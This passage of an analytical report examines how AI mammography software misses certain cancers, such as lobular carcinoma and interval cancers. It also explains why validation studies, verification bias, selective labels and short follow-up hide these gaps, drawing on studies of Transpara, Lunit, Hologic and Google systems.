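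Size also mattered in the Korean study, and less clearly in the Norwegian one. In Norway, the invasive cancers found at screening had a median diameter of 10 mm in the lowest 70% of the ranking, 10 mm in the middle group and 13 mm in the top 3%, so small size alone didn't explain a low ranking. In the German study, Transpara found 92% of invasive cancers up to 10 mm, slightly more than its 89% for all cancers.

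One would expect any reader to miss a larger share of small tumours than of large ones, because there is less to see. The German result suggests that good software can narrow this gap.

### Invasive lobular carcinoma

Invasive lobular carcinoma is an obvious candidate for a blind spot. It makes up as much as 15% of invasive breast cancers (Zhang and Peng, 2025, *Unique Molecular Alteration of Lobular Breast Cancer*). In about 90% of cases, the cancer cells lack E-cadherin, a protein that binds neighbouring cells together. The cancer cells spread through the breast singly or in thin lines rather than in a clump, and the tissue around them forms little of the dense, scar-like material that makes other tumours stand out.

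On a mammogram, lobular carcinoma may appear only as a distortion or a faint asymmetry, sometimes visible from just one angle. Calcifications are uncommon, with reported rates from 0% to 24%, according to *Breast Radiologists' Perceptions on the Detection and Management of Invasive Lobular Carcinoma*. A review, *Lobular Breast Cancer*, puts the sensitivity of mammography at 57% to 81% for lobular cancers, compared with 63% to 98% for breast cancer in general. Lobular carcinoma is fairly rare, subtle and easy for radiologists to overlook, three of the conditions under which a model might be expected to fail.

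The measured sensitivity of AI varies widely. In *Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence System for Detection of Invasive Lobular Carcinoma*, Arce, Vijay and colleagues (2023) tested cmAssist, from the American company CureMetrix, on 153 lobular cancers in 124 patients. The system marked 80% of the cancers, including all 34 that appeared as calcifications but only 55% of the 22 that appeared as distortions.

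Even the 80% figure overstates the software's performance, because the sample left out lobular cancers that no reader could see on the mammogram. The software also made an average of 3.9 false marks per mammogram, and with that many marks it will sometimes hit a cancer by chance.

At the other extreme, Lunit's software detected 28 of 29 lobular cancers (96.6%) at the 10% threshold among women who had come for screening or diagnostic mammograms. One more miss would have lowered the figure to 93%. *Can Artificial Intelligence Beat Humans in Detecting Breast Malignancy on Mammograms?* reports the lowest sensitivity, 40%, based on only five mammograms. The software identified well-formed masses in two and missed the distortion in the other three.

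A 2026 study tested Genius AI Detection, software for three-dimensional mammograms made by the American company Hologic. Hologic describes a sample from Massachusetts General Hospital with 239 lobular cancers. Radiologists had found 195 at screening, and the other 44 were diagnosed within a year of a negative result. MedImaging's *AI Detection Tool Improves Identification of Lobular Breast Cancer* (2026) reports that the software located close to 90% of confirmed lobular cancers, and 43% of those that radiologists had read as negative.

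Those two percentages are hard to reconcile if the first refers to all 239. The software would have found about 19 of the 44, so it could have reached 90% overall only by finding all the other 195. *Can Adjunctive AI Enhance DBT Detection of Invasive Lobular Cancer?* (Hall, 2026) gives a more detailed account, with slightly different counts, based on an interview with the radiologist Leslie Lamb. In 224 women, sensitivity was 82.1% for radiologists alone and 89.3% for radiologists with the software. The software located 88.6% of the cancers that radiologists had found and 16 of the 40 they had missed.

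That works out at about 179 of 224, or 80%, for the software alone. The 89.3% is the share found by radiologists, the software or both. It would hold in practice only if radiologists acted on every correct mark, which a study of old images can't test. MedImaging also notes that the study gave no false-positive or recall rates.

The same hospital had tested the software earlier on breast cancers of all types. It located 90% of 500 cancers that radiologists had found and about a third of 100 that they had missed, according to Fierce Biotech's *Hologic breast cancer study bolsters use of mammogram AI*. That is again about 80% overall. Patient Care Online's *AI Detects Nearly One-Third of Breast Cancers Previously Undetected by Radiologists* adds that the software was less effective on lobular cancers than on the more common ductal type. The two studies suggest that this gap was probably modest,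 though they used different samples.

The most useful comparisons show what radiologists and software each found in the same women. In the German study, Transpara found 13 of 14 lobular cancers, while the average radiologist would have found seven. Four of the nine invasive cancers that only the software found were purely lobular. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors*, which examined second cancers in the opposite breast, has a similar result. Of the 17 lobular cancers that radiologists or the software found, both found eight, the software alone found another eight, and radiologists alone found one.

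| Software | Lobular cancers | Found by software | Found by radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| cmAssist | 153 | 80% | not measured |
| Genius AI Detection | 224 | about 80% (calculated) | 82% |
| Transpara | 14 | 93% | 50% (average single reader) |
| Lunit Insight MMG | 29 | 97% | 82% |
| Software in the study of second cancers | 17 | 94% (calculated) | 53% (calculated) |

The samples in the last three rows are small, and both the last sample and the German one leave out every lobular cancer that radiologists and software both missed. Still, none of these comparisons supports the idea that AI systems in general are blind to lobular carcinoma. Radiologists appear to have at least as much trouble with it. *Large Mammography Study Shows AI-Aided DBT Bolsters Cancer Detection* (Hall, 2026) reports on a study of more than 100,000 three-dimensional examinations and says that radiologists found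 more lobular cancers when they had AI support.

Training data may explain why some systems do so well. Lehnen and colleagues note that the developers of Transpara trained it on more than 10,000 biopsy-proven cancers and on earlier mammograms that radiologists had wrongly passed as negative. Labelling those mammograms correctly would reduce the mislabelling problem described earlier. No one has tested this explanation by training the same system without the earlier mammograms.

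### Women with earlier surgery or biopsy clips

Breast surgery can leave a distortion that looks like cancer, and doctors often leave a small metal clip in the breast to mark where they took a biopsy. Validation studies have often excluded women with either. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues, 2026) examined 24,427 screening mammograms from Johns Hopkins, in the United States, where radiologists used Transpara 1.7.4-A. This version scores each examination from 1 to 98, with "intermediate" starting at 43 and "elevated" at 75.

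| Women | Examinations | Cancers | Rated intermediate or elevated, with cancer | Rated elevated, without cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No surgery or clip | 19,287 | 164 | 151 (92.1%) | 2.7% |
| Earlier surgery | 2,647 | 21 | 19 (90.5%) | 5.9% |
| Clip only | 2,493 | 20 | 18 (90.0%) | 6.2% |

The software had no obvious blind spot in these women, but each group had only about 20 cancers. The confidence intervals for sensitivity reach down to about 70%, so the study could have missed a sizeable gap. The software also raised about twice as many false alarms in these women, which could lead radiologists to take its warnings less seriously.

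In this study, radiologists had passed 18 of the cancers as negative. The software marked the right spot in only three of them, marked the wrong area in seven, and gave eight of the examinations a low score. But ten of the 18 women had neither surgery nor a clip, so the result provides little evidence about how either affects the software. Nine of the 18 cancers were found on MRI scans of women at high risk, and some of those may not have been visible on the mammogram.

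The study of second cancers gives more reason for concern about surgery. Its counts imply that the software missed 26 of 161 cancers (16%) in women who had had breast-conserving surgery, and 12 of 148 (8%) in women who had had a breast removed. The cause of the difference is unclear. A surgical scar can't have hidden the new cancers, because they were in the opposite breast.

### What carries over from one system to another

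Few of these weaknesses appear in every system. cmAssist did very poorly on distortions and Vara's software had some difficulty with them, but Transpara found 92% of those in the German study. Vara's software and cmAssist both did best on calcifications, while the commercial model for three-dimensional mammograms mentioned earlier was weak on them. The effects of tumor size and receptor type also varied between studies.

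The studies include too few in situ cancers to show whether AI systems tend to miss them. *Artificial intelligence in the radiologic assessment of ductal carcinoma in situ* describes a study in which Transpara found 12 of 13 such cancers and radiologists found all 13. In another study, Lunit's software found all nine and radiologists found eight. In the German study, Transpara found 14 of 16.

All the systems with suitable data do much worse on cancers that radiologists missed than on cancers that radiologists found, as Transpara did in the earlier Norwegian study. Vara's software placed 81.5% of the Norwegian screen-detected cancers in its top 3%, but only 19.0% of the interval cancers. Hologic's software located 90% of screen-detected cancers and about a third of interval cancers. RSNA's *AI Catches One Third of Interval Breast Cancers* reports a similar rate for interval cancers in another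 study. At Johns Hopkins, Transpara marked the right spot in 92% of the cancers that radiologists found and 17% of those they missed.

Much of that difference must come from tumours that nobody could have seen at the time, but the software also misses many of the cancers that radiologists miss, though it catches some of them.

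## Why do training and validation fail to reveal the gap?

Developers test a model before they sell it, but the test can miss even a weakness as large as the one in the invented example. That model found 40% of cancers with a rare presentation and 92% of the rest, for an overall sensitivity of 89.4%. Suppose its developers test it on 200 cancers, which would take more than 33,000 examinations to collect at the German programme's rate of about six cancers per 1,000 women. The model would find about 179 of them, compared with 184 if it had no blind spot.

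Chance alone can easily produce a difference of five cancers, because a second sample of 200 would give a slightly different result from the first. The usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the sensitivity and n is the number of cancers. With p = 0.894 and n = 200, the margin is 4.3 percentage points, but the blind spot lowers sensitivity by only 2.6 percentage points. The developers would need about 540 cancers to shrink the margin to that size. Even then, they would have no reason to suspect a blind spot, because finding 89% of cancers is a respectable result and they wouldn't know that the model should reach 92%.

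### What labels for the presentation would add

If a radiologist had recorded how each of the 200 cancers looked, the model could be tested separately on the ten with the rare presentation. It would be expected to find four. The simple formula is unreliable for so few cases, so statisticians calculate an "exact" interval directly from the probabilities of each possible count. For four out of ten, the exact 95% interval runs from 12% to 74%, which is very wide but excludes 92%. A model that found 92% of such cancers would find four or fewer out of ten about once in 24,000 tests. Recording each cancer's appearance would therefore be enough to reveal the gap using the same 200 images.

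Labels help much less with a presentation that makes up 1% of cancers. The test set would contain only two such cancers, and if the model missed both, the exact confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from 0% to 84%. The model could be one that never finds this presentation or one that finds most cases of it. Missing both is also weak evidence of a blind spot if the developers check many presentations. If they checked 20, with two cancers each, a model with 92% sensitivity for every presentation would still have about a 12% chance of missing both cancers in at least one group. Finding at least one of the two cancers reveals almost nothing either, because a model that finds only 40% of the cancers in a group would do so in 64% of tests.

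In *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology* (2022), Homeyer, Geißler and colleagues advise developers to decide how narrow a confidence interval they need before collecting any images, and to make every relevant subset large enough to analyse separately. For rare presentations, this requires very large datasets. To measure a sensitivity of 40% to within 10 percentage points, developers need about 92 cancers with the presentation. If 5% of cancers have it, they need 1,840 cancers in total, or about 300,000 screening examinations. If only 1% have it, they need about 1.5 million examinations.

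Few studies are that large. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's software on past examinations of 45,602 women from two London screening centres. It compared two human readers with one human reader plus the software, with pairs of readers settling disputed cases. It found no notable differences between the two arrangements in any subgroup. But 25 of the 29 subgroups based on the women, their screening history and the equipment had fewer than 300 cancers, as did 11 of the 14 based on the type of cancer. Some had fewer than 20. In groups that small, the study could have missed a serious gap.

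### Test sets with the same gaps as the training data

Randomly splitting one collection of images into training and test sets prevents a model from scoring well by memorising individual images, but it also makes the two sets resemble each other. If the collection has almost no examples of one form of a cancer, both sets will have almost none. If radiologists have labelled a fifth of the cancers of that form as healthy, about a fifth will be mislabelled in each set.

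Shortcuts carry over from training to validation data in the same way, which is why the MRI network described earlier did so well in validation. Homeyer and colleagues warn that this can make test results too optimistic when the data come from a shared source. They also describe a more basic mistake in pathology, where developers cut each slide into small tiles. If developers assign the tiles to training and validation at random, pieces of the same slide end up in both sets.

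The usual remedy is to test on images from other hospitals, but the choice of hospital matters. In the London study, only 0.9% of the images used to train the software came from Siemens machines, although Siemens makes 16% of the machines in the English programme. The first centre had no Siemens images, so a test there could not have shown how the software performed on them. At the second centre, Siemens machines had taken 10.4% of the examinations, including those of 35 women with cancer. Among these women, sensitivity was 5.7 percentage points lower for the arrangement with the software than for two human readers. The 95% interval ran from 14.3 points lower to no difference, so this is only a warning sign.

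Results can also differ between hospitals in a single programme. Bergan and colleagues found that Transpara gave its top score to 94.8% of the cancers detected by screening in Stavanger and 85.6% of those in Bergen. A vendor that tested it only in Stavanger would have expected it to miss about one such cancer in 20, but in Bergen it would have missed about one in seven.

Testing a model at another hospital can expose a problem only if that hospital's data differ from the training data in the relevant way. The hospital may have different scanners, but its labels also come from radiologists. If radiologists everywhere tend to overlook faint distortions, every hospital's records will list some women with cancers that appear this way as healthy, and adding more hospitals will not correct this.

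Test sets also leave out cases that the software can't process. The London researchers excluded 8.7% of women, including those with breast implants and those with more or fewer than the standard four images. The study therefore did not measure the software's sensitivity in these women.

### Credit for marking the wrong spot

Many studies count a cancer as found if the software gives the whole examination a high enough score, even if the area that produced the score was not where the cancer was. *AI to Reduce the Interval Cancer Rate of Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (Bahl, Langarica and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter rule. It tested Lunit's software for three-dimensional mammograms on the last screening examinations of 224 women before a diagnosis of interval cancer. Two radiologists checked whether the software's marks matched the site of the later cancer. The marks matched in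 73 women (32.6%). Of the 334 cancers that radiologists had detected at screening, the software located 282 (84.4%).

RSNA's *AI Catches One-Third of Interval Breast Cancers Missed at Screening* (2025) describes a case from the study in which the two scoring methods disagree. A 58-year-old woman was diagnosed with cancer in her left breast eight months after a normal screening result. The software had scored an area in her right breast 89 out of 100, but that area turned out to be an unchanged scar from earlier surgery. Scoring by examination would have counted this as a detected cancer.

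At the same threshold, the software flagged 47 of 333 examinations of healthy women, or 14%. If it flagged something unrelated equally often in the 151 women whose cancers it did not locate, scoring by examination would count roughly 21 of them as detections and raise the measured sensitivity from 33% to about 42%.

Three other studies give both figures for interval cancers: the London study; *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (Moshina, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), which covers three-dimensional mammograms from Bergen; and the Johns Hopkins study by Ambinder and colleagues of women with and without earlier breast surgery.

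| Software and place | Interval cancers | Examination flagged | Cancer itself marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, London | 136 | 27% | 16% |
| Transpara, Bergen | 46 | 59% | 35% |
| Transpara, Johns Hopkins | 18 | 56% | 17% |

The thresholds differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the products, and the last two samples are small. But in every row, at least two-fifths of the apparent detections no longer count when the mark has to be in the right place.

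Scoring by examination also makes a blind spot look smaller, because a model gets more undeserved credit where it misses more cancers. Suppose the model in the invented example flags something irrelevant in 15% of the examinations whose cancers it misses. Its apparent sensitivity rises from 40% to 49% for the rare presentation but only from 92% to 93% for the rest, so the apparent gap narrows by eight points.

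A mark in the wrong place may not help the patient. Warren and colleagues studied 84 women with cancer whom the software had flagged but whom a pair of readers then chose not to recall. In 36 of them, the software had not marked the cancer. The readers also dismissed correct marks, including in 24 women where the cancer was the only thing marked. Before these decisions, one human reader and the software had flagged 32.4% of the interval cancers between them, and afterwards 8.8% remained flagged.

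An AI mark can land on a cancer by chance. *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?* reports on 120 Norwegian interval cancers to which Transpara had given its top score. The software marked the right place in 93 of them. Radiologists who knew each cancer's location classified 37 of those 93 as true negatives, meaning they saw nothing there that justified a recall. The mark was correct in both views of the breast in 12 of the 25 cases with fairly clear signs of cancer, compared with 14 of the 68 where signs were vague or absent. A random mark is unlikely to land on the cancer in both views, so some of the matches in the second group may be coincidences.

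### Cancers that nobody found

Requiring the right location helps only with cancers that doctors eventually diagnosed. A woman whose tumour nobody found is labelled healthy. This label harms training, as described earlier, and also hides the harm in testing, because a low score for her images counts as correct and a high score counts as a false alarm.

This is a case of verification bias, which *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025) describes as a missing-data problem because the true disease status of unverified patients is unknown. Screening data make the problem harder to notice because the entry for these patients is "no cancer" rather than blank.

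To see the effect on a blind spot, suppose that in the invented example radiologists overlook 25 of the 50 cancers with the rare presentation, and that follow-up reveals none of those 25. People and software tend to have trouble with the same images, so assume the model misses 20 of the 25 overlooked cancers but only 10 of the 25 that radiologists found. For simplicity, assume also that the records contain every cancer with another presentation.

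| Invented example | In reality | In the records |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers with the rare presentation | 50 | 25 |
| Of these, found by the model | 20 | 15 |
| Sensitivity for the rare presentation | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all cancers | 5% | 2.6% |
| Overall sensitivity | 89.4% | 91.2% |

The rare presentation now looks both rarer and easier to detect. The five overlooked cancers that the model correctly flagged count as false alarms. A test set of 200 recorded cancers would include about five with this presentation, and the model would find three of them. The exact 95% confidence interval for three out of five is 15% to 95%, which includes 92%. Labelling the presentations exposed the gap when the records were complete, but it would not do so here.

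The problem is most obvious in studies that count only cancers detected at screening, because these cancers enter the data when somebody recalls the woman. In the London study, the two human readers had a sensitivity of 100% for these 352 cancers before the disputed cases were settled, because every woman in the group had been recalled by at least one of them. That figure follows from the definition and doesn't measure how well they read mammograms. Their combined sensitivity was 15.4% for interval cancers and 12.8% for cancers found at the next round, three years later.

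A cancer that both readers missed cannot count against the software, as with the German dataset described earlier. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* (Kühl, Elhakim and colleagues, 2023) shows how much the result depends on which cancers count. The researchers ran Lunit's software on 249,402 examinations from southern Denmark and compared it with the first of the two radiologists who read each one.

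| Cancers counted | Software's sensitivity | First radiologist's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Detected at screening | 79.1% | 84.9% |
| Also interval cancers | 63.6% | 63.5% |
| Also cancers found at the next round or up to seven years later | 35.9% | 31.5% |

The two figures in the middle row are almost equal because the researchers chose the software's threshold to make them so. At that threshold, the radiologist has the higher sensitivity in the top row and the software has the higher sensitivity in the bottom row. No row gives the true sensitivity, because the top row leaves out cancers that both radiologists missed and the bottom row includes tumours that may not have existed at screening. Kühl and colleagues acknowledge the verification bias, which arises because nobody followed up women whom only the software would have recalled. They suggest that the bottom row may be closer to the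 truth, but a cancer diagnosed six years later is poor evidence that a tumour was visible at screening.

With interval cancers included, the Danish data also show that the software did worse on lobular cancer, finding 52% of 228 invasive lobular carcinomas compared with 65% of 1,387 ductal cancers. The first radiologist's results were almost identical. In the smaller study described earlier, Lunit's software found 28 of 29 lobular cancers. That study used a far lower threshold, which explains part of the difference, and the interval cancers in the Danish data probably explain some of the rest.

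Researchers can also err in the other direction. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* calculates sensitivity in two ways. One counts an interval cancer as detected if the software would have sent the examination for further review. The other counts every interval cancer as missed, whatever score the software gave the examination.

### When the labels depend on who was tested

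In many areas of medicine, researchers exclude patients who have no test result instead of counting them as healthy. This creates selective labels, meaning that outcomes are known only for patients whom doctors sent for testing. The effect on a model's measured performance depends on how doctors chose those patients.

In *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022) simulated 10,000 patients and a model with a true sensitivity of 0.75. They then hid some of the outcomes and measured sensitivity again using only the patients whose outcomes were still visible.

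| Simulated patients with a known outcome | Measured sensitivity | Measured AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Mostly those who were easy to classify | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Mostly those who were hard to classify | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| All the sick and half the healthy | 0.75 | 0.84 |

In the last row, losing half the healthy patients at random does not bias sensitivity, because sensitivity is calculated only from the sick ones. Measured sensitivity is biased when the sick patients with known outcomes are easier or harder to classify than the other sick patients. Cancers confirmed by biopsy after screening are likely to be the easier ones, since a radiologist had to notice them first. If so, a model's measured sensitivity will be too high, as in the second row. Corbin and colleagues recovered the true values by weighting the patients, but only because they knew each patient's chance of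 having a label.

### A heart study in which the ranking reversed

Selective labels can also make a model rank patients in the wrong order. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) examines this problem in heart disease, not cancer. Acute coronary syndrome is a sudden fall in the blood supply to the heart muscle. Doctors check for a blocked artery by threading a thin tube called a catheter into the heart's arteries, but only in patients they already suspect of having the syndrome. The study's models had to predict the syndrome from an ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. A completely blocked artery often changes the ECG in a characteristic way. Unstable angina, a form of the syndrome in which the heart is short of blood but shows no measurable damage, can leave the ECG normal.

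The argument begins by dividing the diagnosis Y into two parts:

Y = Y_R or Y_U

Y_R is disease that a model can detect from the ECG, and Y_U is disease that it can't. In the whole population, Y_U is equally common at every ECG reading, so it only makes prediction less accurate.

Testing changes this because doctors also consider symptoms and blood tests, which the model does not receive. They rarely use a catheter on someone with a normal ECG unless something else worries them, and that something is often a sign of Y_U. Patients with a normal ECG who do get tested therefore have Y_U unusually often. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect at any given ECG reading:

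odds of Y_U among tested patients = odds of Y_U among all patients × a/b

Here a is the probability that doctors test a patient with Y_U, and b is the probability that they test a patient without it. For a normal ECG, a is much larger than b. For a very abnormal ECG, doctors test nearly everyone, so a and b are about equal and the odds hardly change.

Schubert and colleagues checked the argument in a simulation that reduced the ECG to a single number from 0 (least suspicious) to 1 (most suspicious). In one version, 70% of the disease was unrecoverable and testing depended fully on the ECG and the other clinical signs. For the least suspicious ECG, the settings give a = 0.815 and b = 0.135, so testing multiplies the odds of Y_U by six. The same settings imply the following risks of disease:

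| Simulated ECG | All patients | Tested | Not tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least suspicious | 35% | 75% | 14% |
| Most suspicious | 56% | 56% | 56% |

Among the tested patients, a normal ECG means a higher risk than an abnormal one, and a model trained on them learns this pattern. The opposite is true of the untested patients, so the model's scores ranked them worse than chance, with an AUC of 0.38. A model trained only on the recoverable part had an AUC of 0.64. The reversal required both selective testing and a large unrecoverable part. With fully selective testing, the AUC fell below 0.5 once unrecoverable cases made up about 35% to 40% of the disease.

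The researchers then looked for the same pattern in real emergency patients. They trained three ECG models on patients who had received a catheter to predict whether doctors would put in a stent or perform a bypass within 10 days. Among such patients, the models had AUCs of 0.740 to 0.770. Nobody had examined the arteries of the untested patients, so the researchers used major cardiac events in the next 30 days as a proxy for missed disease. The models' AUCs for predicting these events in untested patients were 0.381 to 0.478.

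These two sets of figures measure different outcomes, so we can't attribute the drop between them to selective testing alone. The proxy is also imperfect, because patients can have a cardiac event for other reasons and a missed case may not lead to one.

A second experiment avoids the first of these problems. The researchers trained separate models for different diagnoses, using ECGs from a hospital in Chongqing, China, where every patient had received a catheter. They then used each model to score the same untested emergency patients and compared the scores with the same 30-day events. The model for blocked arteries had an AUC of 0.709, the model for all acute coronary syndrome 0.517, and the model for unstable angina 0.310. Of the tenth of patients who scored lowest for unstable angina, 34.3% had a cardiac event, compared with 5.7% of the tenth who scored highest.

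This fits the theory, but the result may have another cause. Unstable angina excludes a heart attack by definition, so a model trained to recognise it probably learned to give low scores to ECGs that suggest a heart attack. That would make its ranking misleading in any group of patients. Its AUC for cardiac events was already 0.402 among emergency patients who had received a catheter, so the reversal was not limited to untested patients.

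Schubert and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that something similar could happen in mammography. Cancer in situ often shows up as calcifications, whereas lobular cancer can be invisible on a mammogram and be found another way. At Johns Hopkins, for example, eight of the interval cancers were found as a lump that could be felt. Because some women have a biopsy because of a lump, a model trained only on women who had a biopsy could learn that a normal-looking mammogram indicates cancer.

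A full reversal seems less likely in a screening programme. Radiologists there recall women mainly because of the mammogram, which the model also receives, and the training data include the many women who never had a biopsy. The greater danger is that some of those women have cancer but are labelled healthy. The heart study still shows the need to check a screening model on people whom doctors did not choose to test, using evidence that does not depend on that choice.

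## What do outcome records show after a model misses a cancer?

Suppose a cancer shows on a mammogram only as a faint distortion, and the model gives the image a low score. If the programme doesn't have a radiologist read low-scoring images, the woman receives a normal result. Nobody recalls her or takes a biopsy, so her file contains a mammogram, a low score and no diagnosis, just as a healthy woman's would.

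The file changes only if something other than the model leads a doctor to the cancer. Ambinder and colleagues report that the 18 cancers that radiologists at Johns Hopkins had passed as negative were found a median of 239 days later. Some were found through the lumps and MRI scans mentioned earlier, and a chest scan happened to reveal one. Most women in a screening programme never have an MRI scan, so cancers like those that MRI revealed at Johns Hopkins would usually stay hidden for longer. The next screen may find them, or a hospital that does not share its records with the programme may, or they may never be found.

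### How each ending labels the original image

The label on the original mammogram depends on the dataset's rules. In *Deep Neural Networks Improve Radiologists' Performance in Breast Cancer Screening*, Wu, Phang and colleagues (2019) looked for a biopsy within 120 days of each of 229,426 examinations from New York University, and labelled an examination as free of cancer if they found none.

*A deep learning algorithm for reducing false positives in screening mammography* (2022) describes a stricter rule, which counted a normal mammogram as negative only if the woman came back at least two years later and had no biopsy anywhere in her records. The researchers labelled interval cancers separately and left out examinations they could not classify. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), Kelly, Wilson and colleagues tested Google's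 software on past examinations from five British screening services. They followed women for 39 months and also counted cancers found at the next screen.

The table applies the three rules to one missed cancer.

| What happens after the miss | Biopsy within 120 days | Two years' follow-up, no biopsy | 39 months' follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lump leads to a diagnosis at eight months | Healthy | Interval cancer | Cancer |
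| The next screen finds the cancer | Healthy | Left out | Cancer |
| The records show no later screen or diagnosis | Healthy | Left out | Left out |
| The next screen misses the cancer too | Healthy | Healthy | Healthy |

Under the 120-day rule, a cancer found at the next screen produces two images with opposite labels. The later mammogram is labelled as cancer because a biopsy soon followed it. The earlier one, on which the same tumour was smaller and fainter, stays in the data labelled as healthy.

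Tumours found late are often much larger. *A comparison of tumour characteristics of screen-detected and interval cancers* (Kilburn-Toppin, Rothwell and colleagues, 2026) covered 55,010 women at one UK site. The median diameter was 14 mm for the 463 cancers found at screening and 21.5 mm for the 260 interval cancers. These were different tumours, and interval cancers tend to be more aggressive, so the difference does not measure how much a missed cancer grows. Twenty-nine invasive interval cancers offer a closer comparison, because reviewers could see them, with hindsight, on the earlier mammogram. Their median diameter at diagnosis was 32 mm.

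Researchers can instead use the late diagnosis to label the earlier image. Warren and colleagues did this in the London study by drawing a box on the original mammogram around the place where the cancer later appeared. But the tumour may not have been there yet, in which case an image that shows no cancer is labelled as cancer. Even when a biopsy promptly follows a mammogram, the lesion may not be visible on the image. In the New York data, radiologists could not find the biopsied lesion on the mammogram in about a third of the examinations that had led to a biopsy, although most of those lesions were benign.

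Some datasets have no way to correct a miss. *MammoDiff*, which describes software for finding abnormal areas on mammograms, used labels from radiologists' reports, which were not systematically linked to pathology results. If the radiologist missed a cancer and reported the mammogram as normal, the label remains normal even after a surgeon removes the tumour.

### Follow-up that stops too soon

The UK screens women every three years, and a large share of the missed and new cancers surface late in that interval. Kilburn-Toppin and colleagues counted 260 of these interval cancers, with 53 appearing in the first year after the screen, 78 in the second and 129 in the third. A dataset with only one year of follow-up would label about four-fifths of these women as healthy, and one with two years would still label about half of them that way.

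Countries that screen more often need less follow-up time, but the cut-offs still vary. *Subgroup Performance of a Commercial Digital Breast Tomosynthesis Model* counted interval cancers for 12 months in an American dataset. *TRUST* (2026), a paper about which mammograms software can safely dismiss, used Canadian data in which a normal case needed at least two years without an interval cancer. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a Norwegian study, required two further negative screening rounds, with up to six years of follow-up. A public Swedish dataset groups each woman's images by time before diagnosis (under 60 days, 60 to 729 days, or longer) instead of using a single cut-off. With this dataset, *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Detection and Short-Term Breast Cancer Risk Models* could separate cancers found at screening from interval cancers and from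 images taken years before diagnosis.

Counting only interval cancers also leaves out the many cancers found at the next screening round. Kelly and colleagues studied 876 cancers found at the original screen, 336 interval cancers and 789 found at the next round. The next round accounted for more than two-thirds of the cancers diagnosed after the original screen, although many of the tumours found then had probably not formed when the first images were taken.

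Long follow-up helps only if the diagnosis reaches the dataset. Norwegian law has required doctors to report cancers to a national registry since 1953, and *Artificial Intelligence Algorithm for Subclinical Breast Cancer Detection* reports that the registry is 98.8% complete for breast cancer. A woman treated for cancer in another city still appears in it. The American dataset has no comparable way to capture cancers treated elsewhere, so the researchers excluded women who had left the healthcare system.

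British screening services fall between the two. Both Kelly and colleagues and Warren and colleagues found fewer interval cancers in the local databases than the national system reported, and added known cases from other years to make up the number. A developer who relied on the local records alone would have counted the women whose cancers were missing from them as healthy. Ward, Warren and colleagues (2023), in *Symposium Mammographicum 2023*, described OPTIMAM, a British image collection that both studies used. It held 17,986 malignant cases but only 3,104 with images from before an interval cancer, or about one for every six. At the UK site there was more than one interval cancer for every two found at screening. The comparison is rough because OPTIMAM samples cases instead of collecting them all, but it suggests that missed cancers are scarce in the images available for training.

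Like Leibig and colleagues, Kelly and colleagues excluded women without follow-up. They acknowledged that this may have removed underserved women who could not attend regularly. If a model has a weakness that is more common among these women, excluding them also removes evidence of it.

### Apparent sensitivity in an invented example

The model in the earlier invented example found 40% of cancers with an uncommon presentation. If it screens 100 women with such cancers and no radiologist reads the low-scoring images, it finds 40 of the cancers and misses 60. Suppose 18 of the missed cancers later surface and are linked to the original screen. The records still list the other 42 women as healthy.

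The records then contain 58 cancers, of which the model found 40, giving an apparent sensitivity of 69%. If nobody had traced any of the missed cancers, the records would contain only the 40 that the model found, and its sensitivity would appear to be 100%. In general:

apparent sensitivity = s / (s + t(1 − s))

Here s is the true sensitivity and t is the share of missed cancers that someone traces. With s = 0.4 and t = 0.3, the result is 0.4/0.58, or 69%. The same formula gives the figures for the other presentations:

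| Invented example | Uncommon presentation | All others | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| True sensitivity | 40% | 92% | 89.4% |
| Apparent, with 30% of misses traced | 69% | 97% | 96.6% |
| Apparent, with no misses traced | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When only some missed cancers are traced, the model's apparent sensitivity rises most for the presentation it detects worst. The apparent gap in sensitivity between the presentations falls from 52 percentage points to 28, and it disappears if no missed cancers are traced. These figures assume that missed cancers are equally likely to be traced whatever their presentation, which is optimistic. If cancers with the uncommon presentation grow slowly and only 10% of the missed ones surface in time to be counted, the model's apparent sensitivity to them is 87%.

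The traced cases are too few to attract attention. Suppose the programme screens 100,000 women a year and 600 of them have a cancer visible on the images. Thirty of those cancers have the uncommon presentation. The model misses 18 of them, and about five of those are later diagnosed as interval cancers. At the rates in the MASAI trial, the programme would have about 160 interval cancers a year, most of them from tumours that were invisible or absent at the screen. Without the blind spot, about one of the 160 would be a traced miss with the uncommon presentation, instead of five. Chance can move a yearly count of 160 up or down by about 25, so four extra cases would not stand out unless someone had recorded how each cancer looked.

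The sensitivity measured at the five British services depends on which cancers are counted, as it did in the Danish data. Kelly and colleagues found that Google's software had a sensitivity of 91.3% for cancers found at the original screen. When they also counted interval cancers and cancers found at the next round, the software's sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader.

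Specificity barely changed, at 94.1% and 94.3%, because the 1,125 late cancers were only about 1% of the women whom the first count treated as healthy. Checking for false alarms would therefore not reveal that the records lacked over half of the cancers. Human readers had found the 876 original cancers without the software's help. If the software had decided which women to recall, even the 91.3% would have been too high.

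### What reviewers find on the earlier images

In August 2025, three radiologists went back to the screening images of the 46 Bergen interval cancers mentioned earlier, to judge whether a reader should have caught them. They knew where each tumour was and had the later diagnostic images beside them. Moshina and colleagues reported the results in four classes:

| Class | What the screening images showed at the cancer site | Cancers |
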